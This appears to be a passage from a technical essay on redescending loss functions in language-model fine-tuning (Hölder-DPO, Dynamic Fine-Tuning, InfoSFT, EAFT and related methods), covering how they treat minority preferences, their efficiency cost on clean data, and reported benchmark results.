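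When γ is above 2, a margin that starts below −log[p/(1 − p)]/(γ − 2) falls without limit, and the model's probability of preferring the response that most people rejected approaches 1. With γ = 6, which gave the best sentiment scores in the Hölder-DPO experiments, this threshold is −0.10 for a pair with 60 percent agreement. At β = 0.1, the margin reaches the threshold if training on related pairs shifts the log-odds between the two responses by about 1 toward the rejected one, which is a small change for whole passages.

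The two-label version of the loss redescends without this distortion.

### Minority opinion as noise

Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the majority opinion in the training data as the target and treats minority opinions as noise to filter out. They think this is often reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions, where most people implicitly share a standard. For opinion formation and deliberative dialogue, they call disregarding minority voices "inappropriate and potentially harmful" and recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups.

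This view of robustness seems closer to majority rule than to utilitarianism, though they describe it as utilitarian. At γ = 2, the optimum is the same for a majority of 51 percent as for one of 99 percent, whereas a utilitarian would count how much each person gains or loses. The majority is also a majority of annotators, who may not resemble the people who use the model.

Using the method to clean data can permanently remove minority views. If 80 percent of people prefer A on every pair and training drives σ close to 1, the method flags the dissenting 20 percent of labels as errors. After those labels are removed, the remaining ones are unanimous, and even DPO can't recover the 80–20 split from them.

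A model trained with a redescending loss can still learn a minority preference if something in the prompt identifies it. For example, if people who write in a certain dialect prefer a different style of answer, the model can learn to associate that style with the dialect, because most prompts in the dialect come from people who prefer it. If nothing in the prompt identifies a minority preference, the loss may ignore it.

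### The cost on clean data

Statisticians call an estimator efficient if its variance on clean data is as low as possible. Resistance to outliers usually costs some efficiency, because a few extreme observations are genuine and contain information. For the mean of a normal distribution with known spread, the density power estimate has a variance that exceeds the sample mean's by a factor of

(1 + γ)³ / (1 + 2γ)^(3/2).

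The variance is 1 percent higher at γ = 0.1, 54 percent higher at γ = 1, and 2.4 times as high at γ = 2. Practitioners therefore usually pick the smallest γ that gives enough protection.

A redescending loss also ignores correct preference labels when pairs share parameters. In the earlier one-parameter model with θ = 2.20, suppose half the pairs have a feature difference of 0.5 and half have a difference of 2. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer the higher-scoring response 75 percent of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 98.8 percent of the time when it is 2. Both kinds of pair contain about the same amount of information about θ. When the difference is 2, nearly all of that information comes from how often judges prefer the lower-scoring response, which happens in about one label in 82.

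DPO gives those upsets full weight, while Hölder-DPO with γ = 1 gives them very little. Hölder-DPO's estimate of θ has 1.8 times the variance of DPO's, so it would need 1.8 times as many clean pairs to match DPO.

Beran's Hellinger estimator is robust and, when the model is correct, fully efficient in large samples, so robustness doesn't always reduce efficiency. But the preference losses tested so far do seem to lose accuracy on correct data in exchange for robustness. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no wrong labels, the fixed redescending loss had nearly twice the relative error of DPO.

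### From preference pairs to single tokens

Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response, and p now stands for the probability the model gives to a token in a demonstration, rather than a share of people. The standard loss is −log p, with gradient −∇p/p. Its push on the token's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, is 1 − p. As with DPO, the push is strongest where the model gives the lowest probability.

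Multiplying this gradient by p gives

p × (−∇p/p) = −∇p,

which is the gradient of the loss −p. The push on the logit becomes p(1 − p) and fades to zero as p does, so this loss redescends. With only two possible tokens it would be the sigmoid loss.

Yongliang Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed this change in *On the Generalization of SFT* and called it Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). They derived it by treating imitation as reinforcement learning. Imitating a token has the same gradient as letting the model generate tokens and giving it a reward of 1/p whenever it produces that token. DFT removes the factor 1/p by multiplying the log loss by p, and the code treats this multiplier as a constant. If the gradient also passed through the multiplier, the loss would be −p log p, and training would lower the probability of every demonstrated token that starts below 37 percent.

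*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied the wider family of losses (1 − p^α)/α, which Zhang and Sabuncu had used for images. As α rises from 0 to 1, the loss goes from the log loss to 1 − p. The exponent α distorts frequencies much as γ does. If a token follows some context with frequency r, its optimal probability for α below 1 is proportional to r^(1/(1−α)). At α = 0.5 the optimal probabilities are proportional to the squared frequencies, and at α = 1 all the probability goes to the most common token.

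A token that the model has never seen in a given context may start with a probability of one in a million, and the loss −p then gives it a weight of about one in a million. This puts new information at a greater disadvantage than in preference data, where every pair starts with σ = 0.5.

### When ignoring improbable tokens helps

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems from the NuminaMath collection, then tested them on five sets of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, averaged 15.9 percent before training, 18.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after DFT. DFT also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning for the other four models, and at each of the four learning rates they tried with the 1.5B model.

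Li and colleagues tested the same loss on tasks that differ in how much the model already knows. The table shows some of their results as average accuracy in percent. In the puzzles, the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of text characters, and only exact answers count.

| Task | Model | Before training | Log loss | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
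| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.6 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The paper explains the pattern by the average probability that a model gives to the training tokens before fine-tuning, which was about 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medicine and 0.01 for the puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B appears in all three groups, so the better loss depends on how well the model's knowledge matches the data, not just on how capable the model is.

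In mathematics, the gain seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens. When Li and colleagues kept the log loss but dropped every token with a probability below 20 percent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.0 percent, almost as high as with the loss −p.

Many of the ignored tokens were probably correct. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT left with the lowest probabilities were generally punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Another equally good solution would use different wording in these places. When Wu and colleagues trained only on solutions whose answers had passed an automatic check, DFT still led ordinary fine-tuning by 9 points, compared with 14 on NuminaMath, so wrong demonstrations can't explain most of the advantage.

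Part of DFT's advantage may come from how Wu and colleagues tested the models. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. A loss that concentrates probability on the most likely token makes such samples less erratic, whether or not the model has learned more mathematics. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) repeated the training but tested the models by taking the most likely token at every step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 61.6 percent on MATH500 after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.2 percent after DFT, whereas Wu and colleagues had measured 43.8 and 64.9 percent with random sampling. Ordinary fine-tuning was ahead in five of the six mathematics comparisons in the rerun, although DFT kept a small lead on the HumanEval programming problems with all three models.

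Concentrating probability also hurts performance when a model gets several attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved 57.4 percent of the MATH500 problems at least once in eight tries after ordinary fine-tuning, but 29.6 percent after DFT. A drop is expected because the optimum of −p keeps only the most common correct answer.

### When the model knows too little

On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored 45 out of 100 for similarity to the correct ones before training. Training with the log loss raised the score to 82, while training with −p lowered it to 10. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to −p reinforcing tokens that the model already gave high probability for bad reasons.

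The problem is milder when the training data teaches facts. Wu and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Accuracy was 31.2 percent before training, 36.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and 30.1 percent after DFT. They recommend the ordinary loss for teaching new facts.

A redescending loss can ignore correct examples because their format is unfamiliar, just as it can when their facts are unfamiliar. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which begin with a marker that the model almost never produces by itself. On the AMC competition problems, the model scored 43.7 percent before training, 52.4 percent after two passes with the ordinary loss and 38.1 percent after DFT. Wu and colleagues found a 9-point lead for DFT on checked solutions from the same collection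 of traces, but they used a model specialised in mathematics, which may have assigned the traces higher probability.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a gentler loss, InfoSFT, which multiplies the log-loss gradient by

p × [log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p))],

or by zero where the bracket is negative. This also redescends, but more slowly. A token with a probability of 1 percent gets 5.6 percent of the multiplier of a token at 50 percent, compared with 2 percent under DFT. InfoSFT beat both the ordinary loss and DFT on mathematics with all three models. On the reasoning traces, it reached 47.5 percent on the AMC problems, better than DFT but still below the ordinary loss.

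For regression, Loh advised starting with a convex loss and then switching to a redescending one. Testing this on the reasoning traces gave mixed results. One pass with the ordinary loss brought the AMC score to 49.2 percent. A second pass with InfoSFT raised it to 50.9 percent. A second ordinary pass raised it slightly more, but InfoSFT gave the best results on the harder AIME problems. Using DFT for the second pass instead lowered the AMC score to 33.6 percent, so a good start doesn't help if the second loss concentrates the probability too much.

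### Separating new information from errors

*PriFT* (2026) sorts the methods that followed DFT into those that weight tokens by probability and those that also use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that probability alone is not enough. If a model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, the correct one can be improbable without conflicting with what the model expects. In their example of a conflict, the model expects "ball" and the training text reads "truncated icosahedron".

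Their method, EAFT, multiplies each token's log loss by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A very improbable token can therefore keep its weight if the model is unsure what comes next. They tested EAFT on 19,000 correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives the average mathematics score and, in brackets, the change in the average score on three general tests.

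| Model | Ordinary loss | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4 (−4.6) | 63.5 (−3.0) | 69.3 (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.5 (−3.2) | 55.3 (−4.1) | 65.5 (−1.1) |
| GLM4-9B | 40.1 (−6.0) | 36.4 (−8.4) | 39.4 (−3.9) |

The models learned about as much mathematics with EAFT as with the ordinary loss, and they forgot less of what they had learned before. With DFT, all three models learned less mathematics than with the ordinary loss, and two of them also forgot more.

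Entropy doesn't show whether the model or the training label is right when they conflict. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to a fact that has since changed, the correction is improbable and the entropy is low, so EAFT suppresses the correction. The same method can't work for preference losses, because they have only two possible labels and σ determines the entropy. When one label has a probability of 1 percent, the other has 99 percent, so the entropy is always low.

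Li, He and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that weights that are never negative can shrink the push from a bad token but can't reverse it. Their method, SCALE, fine-tunes with the ordinary loss and freezes the resulting change. It then learns how strongly to apply that change at each token, including in reverse, by making the model's predictions as certain as possible. SCALE beat DFT by 2 to 6 points on mathematics. But their analysis of a two-answer case shows that the second stage helps only if the model already favours the correct answer, and otherwise strengthens the error.

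*MixSD* (2026) changes the training text rather than the loss. The model generates part of the text with the new fact in its context and part without it, and is then trained on the mixture. The fact itself may still be improbable, but the surrounding words are ones the model would have generated anyway.
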